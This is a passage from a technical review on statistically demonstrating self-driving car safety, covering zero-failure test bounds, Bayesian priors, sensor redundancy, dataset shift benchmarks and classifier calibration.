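Butler and Finelli's argument applies less strongly to cars than to aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human drivers is about 2.7 per 10 million hours, just inside the range that Butler and Finelli called "moderate reliability". A car company can also run thousands of copies of its system, whereas they thought cost would rarely allow more than ten aircraft computers to be tested. A company with a large fleet can therefore show that its cars are as safe as human drivers, though not early on. Being 100 times safer than human drivers would mean about 2.7 deaths per billion hours, which is well inside the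 range they considered untestable.

In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini denied having set any universal numerical limit. How much an engineer can show depends on the system and the other evidence available. They added that faster computers make very long simulated tests practical, but that the doubt is then about whether the simulation and its scoring are right.

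### What prior evidence buys

If testing alone is not enough, its results have to be combined with other evidence, usually through Bayesian inference. This method starts from a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Few engineers could justify a complete prior. When failures are so rare that the test may contain none, arbitrary details of the prior can determine the result.

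*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial statement of the assessor's prior belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". The method then searches every prior distribution that fits the statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

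Let θ be the prior confidence that the car has reached its engineering goal, a death rate of ε per mile, and let p be the human rate that it has to beat. For a test without deaths, the worst prior puts probability θ on the car only just meeting its goal and the rest on its being very slightly worse than a human driver. The odds that the car is acceptable start at θ/(1 − θ), and n clean miles multiply them by e^((p − ε)n). A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the distance required is

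n = ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

With a prior confidence of 90%, this comes to 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but with a prior confidence of 10% it comes to 476 million. At 50% the formula gives about 273 million, so their figure corresponds roughly to an assessor who thinks the car is as likely as not to have met its goal. At 95% it gives zero, because an assessor who is already that sure needs no test driving.

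The dispute is then about where a figure like 90% could come from. Zhao and colleagues suggest separate safety subsystems that do a simple job, such as stopping the car, and that may not need machine learning. Engineers can verify such software by conventional means. This is a reasonable source of confidence when the subsystem can detect a problem on its own, but a weaker one when it relies on the main perception network to detect the pedestrian, because a change in conditions that makes the network fail then makes the backup fail too.

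A single death removes the advantage. In the example, the assessor also assumes that no car can have a death rate below 10^-15 per mile, because of things like burst tyres. After a death, the least favourable prior is one under which a car that meets its goal is almost perfect, so the death would be very unlikely unless the car is unsafe. With one death, the same formula raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. With 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues find that their method requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the others they compared, which they defend as in the interest of public safety. By the same logic, a company that relies on strong prior confidence to shorten its testing should accept a very large increase in the required miles when the car kills someone.

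### Testing the neural network itself

Some of that prior confidence might come from tests of the perception network before it goes on the road. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a test for image classifiers, using the example of a network that looks for obstacles in front of driverless freight trains. The test estimates the residual error, which is the chance that the trained network still misclassifies. A companion paper, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023), outlines the procedure.

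The testers first divide all the images that the network labels "obstacle" into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can be gradually turned into the other without changing the network's output. The testers then draw obstacle images at random from a large database until every class has come up at least once. Working out how many draws this takes is called the coupon collector's problem. With 100 equally likely classes, it takes 519 draws on average.

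Next, the testers suppose that there is a further, hidden group of a given size, made up of obstacles that the network mistakes for empty track. They calculate how much more testing would almost certainly reveal a member of this group, then do that testing. If none appears, they conclude, with a stated confidence, that no group of that size exists. If too many misses appear, the developers retrain the network and the procedure starts again.

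The procedure is still subject to the zero-failure bound. If the hidden group makes up a fraction u of obstacles, the chance of drawing at least one member in n draws is 1 − (1 − u)^n, which reaches 95% when n is about 3/u. Ruling out a group that makes up one obstacle in a million therefore still takes about three million images. The classes add evidence that the test exercised the inside of the network widely, which Peleska and colleagues consider essential. This evidence is useful because three million similar images could leave much of the network untested. But the method cannot reveal a kind of obstacle that is missing from the database.

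### When the test breaks the assumptions

Every figure so far depends on four assumptions: the test cases are independent, they are drawn from the conditions the car will meet, the software does not change, and the labels are correct. Real driving tests violate all four to some extent.

Consecutive video frames, like the ten looks at one pedestrian in the earlier example, are not independent cases. If each encounter lasts ten seconds and is recorded at ten frames a second, three million frames contain only 30,000 encounters. If errors within an encounter are fully correlated, the frames count as only 30,000 cases, and a test with no errors shows a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 rather than below 1 in a million. If the correlation between frames of the same encounter is only 0.1, a standard correction from survey statistics makes the frames equivalent to about 275,000 independent cases. Encounters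 on the same route in the same weather are also related, so even the number of encounters overstates the number of independent cases.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, measured how doubt about independence affects the conclusions. They applied conservative Bayesian inference to a monitor that either allows the car's planned action or intervenes. If the assessor has any doubt that cases are independent, the guaranteed confidence rises at first as clean cases accumulate, but eventually falls and tends to zero. This happens because an unreliable monitor can also have a very long clean run if easy conditions persist, for example through a dry summer. A long enough run starts to look more like evidence of easy conditions than of a good monitor.

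The test cases must also represent the conditions the car will meet on the road. As with the trams in the earlier example, a test without failures gives no information about conditions it did not include. *Quantifying Dataset Properties for Systematic Artificial Neural Network Classifier Verification* (White, Hond and Asgari, 2020) proposes a measure of how far a test dataset differs from the training data, so that a requirement could state the performance a classifier must maintain as the difference grows. This measure helps an engineer recognise a test that is too easy, but checking whether the test resembles the road requires data from the road.

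Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a self-driving car needs when it moves to a new city, where dataset shift may make it less safe. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, enough for 95% confidence there. An assessor who is certain that city B is no more dangerous for the car needs no further miles. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million miles in city B, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the assessor had 90% prior confidence for city A, but for city B has only the weaker belief that it is no more dangerous.

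The same calculation applies to a new software version, with the old and new versions in place of the two cities. Developers change their software often, partly to fix the failures that testing reveals. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a faulty repair can make a system worse by an unlimited amount, and that only a long further run without failures can rule this out. If a company released new software every month and had to restart testing each time, it would need about 15,000 cars driving non-stop to cover 275 million miles before the next release. An update rarely makes all earlier evidence useless, but how much still applies is a matter of judgement. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the periods between significant updates or changes of environment.

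Label errors become a problem much earlier. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, across the test sets of ten popular benchmarks. A carefully checked driving dataset could be much better than these general benchmarks. But at a 3.3% error rate, three million cases would contain about 99,000 wrong labels, and a perfect classifier would appear to fail 99,000 times. Correcting the errors did not change how the models ranked against one another, so the benchmarks could still show which model was better, but not that a model fails once in a million cases.

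Developers can have people recheck every case where the classifier and the label disagree, but this misses cases where both are wrong in the same way, such as when neither the annotator nor the network notices a person in dark clothing. If annotators overlook half of the pedestrians that the network misses, the test detects only half of the network's failures. Three million cases with no detected failures then show that the failure rate is below two in a million.

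For some decisions, engineers cannot observe the correct label. If a monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. As Salako and Muhammad explain, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on their model of how other road users would have behaved.

The records also need to distinguish needless interventions from missed dangers. In one example, Salako and Muhammad considered a monitor that failed once after about 900 billion clean cases. When the log separated the two kinds of failure, regaining 95% confidence took about 10 trillion more clean cases, roughly a thousand times as many as when the log recorded only "failure". That figure assumed evidence that neither kind of failure could be arbitrarily rare. Without such evidence, no amount of further testing was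 enough. As with a single death, one miss counts heavily against a monitor because a good monitor might practically never miss a danger. An assessor whose log doesn't separate the two kinds of failure can therefore be far too optimistic without knowing it, even with a method designed to be cautious.

### Redundant sensors and common causes

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argued in 2017 that redundancy could greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss one obstacle in 10,000, and the car brakes if either reports something. If their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle with probability

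10^-4 × 10^-4 = 10^-8

Showing a failure rate of 10^-8 directly would take 300 million cases without a failure. Showing 10^-4 for each system takes only 30,000, so if the systems failed independently, the testing would shrink by a factor of 10,000.

Now suppose that 1% of each system's failures have a cause that disables both, such as dense fog. These common-cause failures make both systems fail together at a rate of 0.01 × 10^-4 = 10^-6, which is 100 times the rate under independence. Reducing each system's other failures barely changes the total, and neither does adding a third sensor that the same fog disables.

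This can happen even if the systems share no fault. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in fog, each system misses 1% of obstacles in fog, and neither ever misses one in clear air. Each system's overall failure rate is still 10^-4. Even if the two fail independently in fog, they both miss with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, which is again 10^-6. Littlewood and Strigini give such variation in difficulty as a reason why separately written programs fail together. If one program fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail on it too.

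Butler and Finelli describe a study by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and simultaneous failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions failed independently. Other researchers later confirmed the result. Having several versions still improved reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. The size of the effect does not carry over to cars, because a camera and a lidar work on different physical principles and may well have less in common than 27 programs written to one specification.

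Measuring how much camera and lidar failures depend on each other takes as much data as testing the two together directly, so redundancy doesn't reduce the testing needed. To show that both fail together no more than once in 100 million cases, a developer has to show that the lidar misses no more than one in 10,000 of the obstacles that the camera misses. By the zero-failure bound, this takes 30,000 camera failures with the lidar working every time. At one camera failure per 10,000 cases, the developer needs 300 million cases, the same number as for a direct test. Butler and Finelli made the general point with a system whose versions fail together once in 10 million hours. That is 1,000 times as often as independence predicts, but a 100-year test would most likely still not include a joint failure.

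Redundant sensors make failures of a single sensor easier to find. When the camera misses a pedestrian that the lidar detects, the car can flag the mismatch without anyone labelling it. Joint failures produce no mismatch, so they are the least likely to appear in the log.

The freight-train study shows how much a safety argument can depend on assuming that failures are independent. Gleirscher and colleagues assumed image-recognition channels that each miss 4% of obstacles, which would be far too many for a channel used alone. They paired the channels into modules in which either channel can raise the alarm, so a module misses 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%, of obstacles. With an obstacle or a degraded image twice a day, one module would fail dangerously about 1.3 times in 10,000 hours. (The paper gives a figure about half as large, which does not follow from its own inputs.) If the train has three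 modules and brakes unless all three detect a clear track, the rate falls to 3.4 in 10 billion hours, far below the tolerable rate of one in 10 million.

If only 1% of a module's failures affected all three modules, the rate would be about 1.3 in a million hours, 13 times the tolerable rate. If the train followed the majority of the three modules instead of stopping whenever they disagreed, the rate would be about 6.4 in 10 million hours, too high even if the modules failed independently. A freight train can stop at every disagreement, but a car that did so in traffic would brake for every false alarm from any module.

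Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that fog, snow and sandstorms can affect every camera at once. They expect at least one channel to detect that its images have become blank or noisy and to stop the train. That is plausible for dense fog, but less so for light fog that hides one faint pedestrian and leaves the image looking normal. For the remaining failures, they propose a statistical test of independence that checks whether the pixels one channel relied on for its decision are related to those the other relied on. This seems to be the wrong comparison, because two channels that work well should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle. Channels that rely on different pixels can also still fail together in the same poor light. The test should instead check whether the channels miss the same obstacles, which a developer can find out only by collecting cases in which at least one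 of them fails.

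## Experiments on accuracy when conditions change

The most direct way to study dataset shift is to keep a trained model fixed, change the data, and measure how far its accuracy falls. Researchers developed this method on photograph collections before applying it to driving.

### What experiments on photographs established

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare classifiers. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set of 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave the labellers the same instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, and sampling error could explain only about one point of the drop. When they kept only the easiest new photographs, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. Small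 choices about which pictures to include had therefore changed accuracy by more than ten points, although nobody had intended a shift. The models' ranking was nearly the same on both test sets.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created dataset shift by applying 15 artificial corruptions, including fog, snow, motion blur and sensor noise, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. They divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early deep network. AlexNet misclassified 43.5% of clean photographs and the newer ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9%, a reduction of 45%. On corrupted photographs, the reduction averaged only 23%. The corruptions lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about as much as they lowered AlexNet's.

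New data may be harder to classify, so a fall in accuracy does not always measure the effect of the shift. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) controlled for this by changing the training data and keeping the test data the same where they could. For example, a detector of wheat heads trained on European fields scored 49.6% on North American ones. A detector trained with some of the European images replaced by North American ones scored 63.3% on almost the same test. The North American fields were therefore not too hard to learn, and the 13.7-point difference came from the shift. WILDS contains ten datasets with such gaps, but Koh and colleagues chose them because the gaps were large, and left out several realistic shifts that did little harm.

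Models that are more accurate before a shift are often more accurate after it. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. After a standard rescaling of both axes, the points usually lay close to a straight line. For small photographs with artificial fog, the line accounted for 99% of the variation between models. An engineer who improves a detector on ordinary data can therefore often expect some improvement in fog. The pattern did not always hold, however. On tissue slides from a new hospital, the accuracy of models that were 95% accurate on familiar slides ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

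### Equal on the test set, different on the road

That spread results from underspecification, which means that several different models perform equally well on the training and test data, and the one the developer gets depends on arbitrary details of training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) illustrates this with an epidemic. Early case numbers are enough to estimate how fast infections are growing, but not whether each patient transmits the disease at a high rate for a short time or at a low rate for a long time. Two models can therefore fit the same early cases perfectly and predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

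The same paper describes 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genes. Many genetic variants occur together in clusters, so one variant can represent its cluster, and each model used a different set of representatives. The models performed about equally well on British patients. Their results varied much more on patients from other backgrounds, and a model's rank among British patients barely predicted its rank among these other patients (a correlation of 0.135). For neural networks, the paper recommends retraining the same design several times with different random starting values, then comparing the copies on "stress tests" of conditions that matter in use.

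One stress test reports results separately for groups within the test set. For a pedestrian detector, these groups could be adults and children, or people with lighter and darker skin, by day and by night. Suppose that children are 5% of the pedestrians in a test set, and that a detector misses 2% of adults and 6% of children, or 2.2% overall. A retrained copy that misses 1.8% of adults and 9.8% of children also misses 2.2% overall, so a developer who looks only at the average could release either one. Because children are smaller than adults, researchers have to compare people who occupy a similar number of pixels in similar light before they can fairly attribute a difference between the groups to the training data.

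### Night, fog and snow

Koh and colleagues also tested two shifts on BDD100K, a large collection of images from tens of thousands of American drivers. Their network classified whether each of nine categories, such as pedestrians and traffic lights, appeared in an image. It was right 87.1% of the time on a mixture of day and night images and 89.7% on images not taken in daytime. Moving from New York images to California images lowered its accuracy by only one percentage point.

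This is weak evidence that night doesn't reduce accuracy, because about half of the training images were taken outside daytime and the task was easy. A car can be recognized by its tail lights even when its outline is invisible, and a network that detects one pedestrian and misses three others is still scored correct for "pedestrian". Koh and colleagues point out that other researchers, who tested networks on locating or outlining objects, found worse results at night. Taylor and colleagues also found worse results at night with their general-purpose detector.

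The effect of a shift can depend sharply on its size. Sikar and Garcez trained a network to steer a simulated car, then brightened its images by adding a constant to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The network still followed the road with 40 added, reached its limit at 80, and no longer steered at all at 120. Testing only at 40 would have given little warning of the failure at 120.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent comparison of complete driving models. It uses nuScenes, a set of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, with artificial weather and noise added to the camera images at the highest of five severities. The collision rate is the percentage of planned paths for the next one to three seconds that would have hit something in the recording.

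| Collision rate (%) | Clean images | Fog | Snow | Brightness | Camera noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 1.61 | 5.38 | 6.58 | 2.42 | 5.13 |
| UniAD | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| DistillDrive | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

The collision rate on clean images fell by 95% between ST-P3 (2022) and DiffusionDrive (2025). The increase caused by snow also fell, from about 5 percentage points to 0.3, and DiffusionDrive has a lower collision rate in heavy artificial snow than ST-P3 has in clear weather. But snow multiplied ST-P3's collision rate by four and DiffusionDrive's by five. The gap between clear and snowy conditions has therefore shrunk in absolute terms but not in relative terms, much as Hendrycks and Dietterich found for photographs.

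These results probably overstate the models' robustness in one respect. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) notes that a model with no camera can score surprisingly well on nuScenes if it knows the car's speed and navigation command, because so much of the driving is straightforward. UniAD's small increase in fog may therefore mean that it can still detect what it needs to, or only that the driving required little visual information. The same doubt applies to vision-language models. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tests several of them with corrupted sensor data. Moderate darkening left one model's collision rate at 0.14% and raised its average path error from 0.39 to 0.40 metres. Artificial snow also leaves out much of what real snow does, such as covering lane markings, scattering lidar pulses and making other drivers slow down.

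Tests in real bad weather are hard to interpret because too much changes at once. If the rainy recordings come from a different city, a bad result could be due to the rain or to the streets. *The Constant Eye* (2026) separates the two by using an image generator to change the conditions in recorded scenes while keeping the road layout almost the same. The end-to-end models it tested were fragile even when only the appearance changed. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) varies scene, time of day, season, weather and traffic, both separately and in combination. This seems the right design for driving, since a model that can handle either rain or an unfamiliar town may still fail when it encounters both together.

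### New cities

The standard benchmarks have mostly failed to test models in new places. NAVSIM, the most common benchmark for end-to-end driving, contains recorded scenes from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. A model plans the next four seconds, and a simple simulation scores the plan out of 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and driving comfortably. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) reports that 89.6% of the test scenes lay within four metres of a training scene.

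They divided the same recordings by area, so that only 0.2% of test scenes were that close to a training scene. Then they trained each model once on each division and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The old division's training data usually included the same spot, recorded on another drive.

| Model | Score, old division | Score, division by area | Plans scoring zero, old division | Plans scoring zero, division by area |
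|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

The share of plans that failed outright doubled for the two best models, although average scores changed only modestly. Ego-MLP, whose only input is the car's own motion and which therefore cannot recognise a place, lost only 1.5 points. Most of the other models' loss therefore seems to come from their reliance on memorised places. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed within five metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. The versions trained on the old division also drew road layouts that were not visible to any camera. On nuScenes, a similar division by area raised the collision rate of another model, SparseDrive, from 0.08%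 to 0.79%.

Löwens and colleagues doubt that end-to-end models rely on remembered locations. They removed Pittsburgh from the training data, and DrivoR did no worse on a newer version of NAVSIM, where many scenes are computer reconstructions. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser on ordinary recorded scenes. Both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP, which uses no camera images, lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so perhaps a third of the drop reflects how people drive there rather than what the streets look like. This is still strong evidence of memorisation on recorded scenes. The two results are compatible if memory helps less in reconstructed scenes, a question Poh and colleagues leave open.

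Löwens and colleagues also found a more basic weakness when they replaced DrivoR's view of the test scene with stored information from earlier drives past the same spot, which included the road layout but none of the current traffic. The modified planner scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 for the original and 72.9 for a version with neither cameras nor stored information. Its score for avoiding collisions fell only from 99.0 to 98.3. It drove more cautiously, and in many scenes the car was already braking when the test began, which strongly hinted at what to do for the next four seconds. NAVSIM scores would therefore barely change if a shift made a model blind to other road users. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with longer routes and more demanding encounters, the planner without a view of the traffic did much worse.

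### How much the remedies help

The most reliable remedy is to train on data from the new conditions. One task in the WILDS benchmark is to classify land use in satellite images from later years than the training images, with accuracy measured on the region where the model does worst. Ordinary training reached 32.3%, and including some images from the later years raised this to 48.6%. Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods designed to cope with shift without such images, and all three did slightly worse than ordinary training. CORAL, which pushes the network to produce similar internal features for every source of data, scored 31.7%. IRM, which favours features for which the same final classifier works best in every source, scored 30.0%. Group DRO, which gives extra weight to whichever group has the highest error, scored 30.8%.

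The result was similar on most of the other datasets. The clear exception was detecting abusive comments, where Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56% to 70%. The training data for that task included every group, but some were rare. By analogy, the method might help a car handle night-time work zones that appear too rarely in its training data, but not trams that never appear there.

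Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had already reached a similar conclusion on a larger scale. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven sets of images, each time keeping one source, such as sketches or a particular camera location, out of training. When they tuned ordinary training carefully, it matched or beat the specialised methods. On one popular dataset it reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best published result. Part of that lead came from a larger network and from random changes to the training images, which earlier studies had often not used. The earlier gains were small enough for such details to outweigh them, which supports the paper's conclusion. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that many papers did not explain how they had chosen their settings. If researchers choose settings by looking at results on the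 held-out source, that source no longer tests how well a network handles unseen conditions.

Later work has mostly tried to explain this result. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, argue that the methods differ mainly in how they trade a good fit to the training data against a simpler model. They recommend ordinary training with a complexity penalty, tuned by holding out one source at a time. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that the added penalties worsen the fit to the training data, and proposes applying them only as far as they leave that fit intact. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that accuracy rose from 21% to 60% on an artificial task in which a digit's colour predicts its label in training but predicts the opposite in the test. A specialised method can evidently help a great deal when its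 designers know which misleading cue to remove, but developers of driving models seldom know this in advance.

Augmentation, or altering the training images, is cheaper than collecting new ones. It helps most when the alterations resemble the real shift. Koh and colleagues cite work in which training with artificial blur improved results on real blurry photographs, but Hendrycks and Dietterich cite an experiment in which training on one type of blur did not generalize to other types. For new cities, *CityGen* (2026) generates synthetic street scenes in the style of the target city, trains on those first and then on real recordings from Singapore, and tests in Boston. *The Constant Eye* builds the planner on a large pretrained vision model with fixed weights, to make the planner less sensitive to changes in appearance. Pretraining is not dependable, though. In experiments by Miller and colleagues,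 it changed the relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data for wildlife photographs but not for satellite images.

Other methods adapt a trained model to its new surroundings. *RoCA* (2025) adds a statistical module to existing end-to-end models. When SparseDrive was moved from Boston to Singapore, RoCA cut its collision rate from 0.114% to 0.096%, about a sixth. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) starts from a driving policy trained in Singapore and adapts it to Boston and Pittsburgh using a reward function and no examples of human driving there. The adapted policies did substantially better than the original in both cities.

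A car could also adapt while it drives. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the objection that corruption benchmarks treat every corrupted image as unexpected, although a model in use may meet the same corruption many times. A car in fog, for example, sees thousands of foggy frames in a row. The method of Fang, Cui and colleagues takes advantage of this by adjusting about 0.01% of the model's parameters after each frame. (Their paper's text gives 0.11%, ten times what its own parameter counts imply.) Each adjustment aims to make the detector's outputs more decisive and to bring the position the model predicted a moment ago into agreement with where the car actually went. The method discards any adjustment that does not improve this agreement.

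On average, the method removed only 20% of the extra collisions caused by snow, 23% of those caused by fog and 30% of those caused by camera noise. For UniAD under camera noise, it removed 35%, only slightly more than the 33% removed by the best older method. Both aims were necessary, because when the method checked only the car's position, UniAD's paths became more accurate but its collision rate rose.

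Even these gains may be hard to reproduce on the road. In nuScenes a human was driving, so the model could learn from the car's actual position what a competent driver had done. In a self-driving car, the position results from the model's own plan, so it would match even a bad plan that the car followed exactly. *RoboDriveVLM* reports larger gains from additional sensor inputs and adaptation together, with path errors under corruption down by 50% and collisions by 31%. But it adapts on part of the test data before the test starts, a considerable advantage that a car driving into a sudden snowstorm would not have.

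In practice, developers rely mainly on collecting more data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop, in which the company finds mistakes in its fleet's recordings, corrects the labels, retrains the model and redeploys it. The WILDS results suggest that this should work well for any condition the fleet has already encountered. Outsiders can't easily measure how much it helps, because the model, the data and the roads all change between releases.

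### From benchmark scores to failure rates

None of these experiments measures how often a shift occurs. As with the work zones, the effect of snow on a car's average collision rate depends on how much of its driving is in snow. The benchmark doesn't measure how that share differs between Phoenix and Oslo, and nobody knows how often real weather matches "severity 5". Hendrycks and Dietterich's summary score gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, so frosted glass counts as much as fog. Equal weighting is reasonable for comparing networks, but it makes the score of little use for estimating risk on any particular road.

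The scores also combine errors of different importance. Poh and colleagues broke down the losses in unfamiliar places and found that about half of DrivoR's losses came from plans that left the road by less than half a metre. Almost half of DiffusionDrive's losses came from plans that left it by more than that, and nearly a quarter came from collisions on the road. A plan that leaves the road by half a metre gets the same score whether it puts the car on an empty hard shoulder or a pavement full of people.

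The test sets are also too small to show that failures are rare. The original NAVSIM test has 12,146 scenes. If a model passed all of them, the zero-failure bound would establish only that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 4,000 scenes, and the bound would be weaker after accounting for scenes that come from the same drive. The best models in these experiments still fail in a few of every hundred scenes.

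## Experiments on confidence scores and detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A classifier that makes more mistakes in snow is less dangerous if a warning that its labels have become unreliable lets the car slow down, leave more room or stop. The warning could come from the classifier's own probabilities, which should fall when its accuracy does, or from a separate detector that flags inputs unlike the training data. Safety filters that restrict a car's manoeuvres when its models are uncertain need at least one of these methods to work.

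### Measuring calibration

A classifier's confidence is the highest probability it gives to any label. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(label is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Of 100 labels with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80 should be right. No test set is large enough to check every value of p, so researchers sort predictions into M bins by confidence. They then compare each bin's average confidence (conf) with the share of its labels that are right (acc). The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

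ECE = (n_1/n) × |acc_1 − conf_1| + … + (n_M/n) × |acc_M − conf_M|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 detections and three bins:

| Confidence | Detections | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.07, or 7%. This detector is overconfident because its confidence exceeds its accuracy in every bin.

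A classifier can have a low ECE and still produce useless probabilities. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated by always predicting the class frequencies, whatever the input. In a city where one roadside object in ten is a pedestrian, a detector that output "10% pedestrian" for every object would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the car tell pedestrians from other objects.

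Calibration errors in different slices of the data can also cancel out. Suppose labels with 90% confidence are right 95% of the time by day and 70% at night, and a fifth of them are from night scenes. The accuracy in that bin is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 90%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE even though the detector is badly overconfident at night. Like other routine checks, the ECE is also barely affected by errors in the tiny probabilities that determine whether a car should brake.

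### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were much more overconfident than older, smaller ones. On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a five-layer network of an older design. They explain that once a large network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still reduce the cross-entropy penalty by raising its confidence, so training continues to push the probabilities towards 0 and 1. In one run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the test penalty rose, so the network became more accurate but less well calibrated.

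The remedy they recommend is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by one constant T before the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / [exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. In the earlier example of a person with a bicycle, the scores of 2.0, 1.6, 0.2 and 1.0 gave "pedestrian" a probability of 0.45. With T = 2, it falls to 0.35. Dividing all the scores by T doesn't change which is highest, so the label and the accuracy stay the same. The developer chooses the T that minimises cross-entropy on labelled validation data, which takes a fraction of a second.

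This one number reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and a 152-layer network's ECE on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. On images, it worked better than corrections with thousands of parameters, which overfitted the validation data. But Guo and colleagues assumed that the validation data came from the same distribution as the data the networks would receive in use.

### Calibration after a shift

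Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption fails. They trained networks and fitted the temperature on clean ImageNet photographs, then tested the networks on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, each at five intensities. The table gives the median and upper-quartile ECE across the distorted datasets.

| Method | Median ECE | Upper-quartile ECE |
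|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Calibration got worse with every method as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling still helped on these images, but less as the shift grew. On a dataset of online advertisements, temperature scaling gave worse probabilities than no correction. A network that is well calibrated on its test set can therefore be badly calibrated on the road.

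Ensembles performed best under dataset shift. An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately from different random starting values, whose probabilities are averaged. Underspecification makes the networks differ on unfamiliar inputs, which is useful because any one of them could be confidently wrong, while the average reflects their disagreement. On a clear day, five networks might all give "pedestrian" a probability near 0.98. In heavy snow, they might give 0.98, 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.22, which average 0.60. Dropout gets a similar effect from a single network by switching off random parts of it and averaging many passes. Size alone does not explain the benefit, because networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium and large shifts.

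The main drawback is that ten networks take ten times as much computing time to run as one. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks provided most of the benefit. Averaging also can't help when all the networks make the same mistake, which is likely if they learned from the same recordings and those recordings contain no trams.

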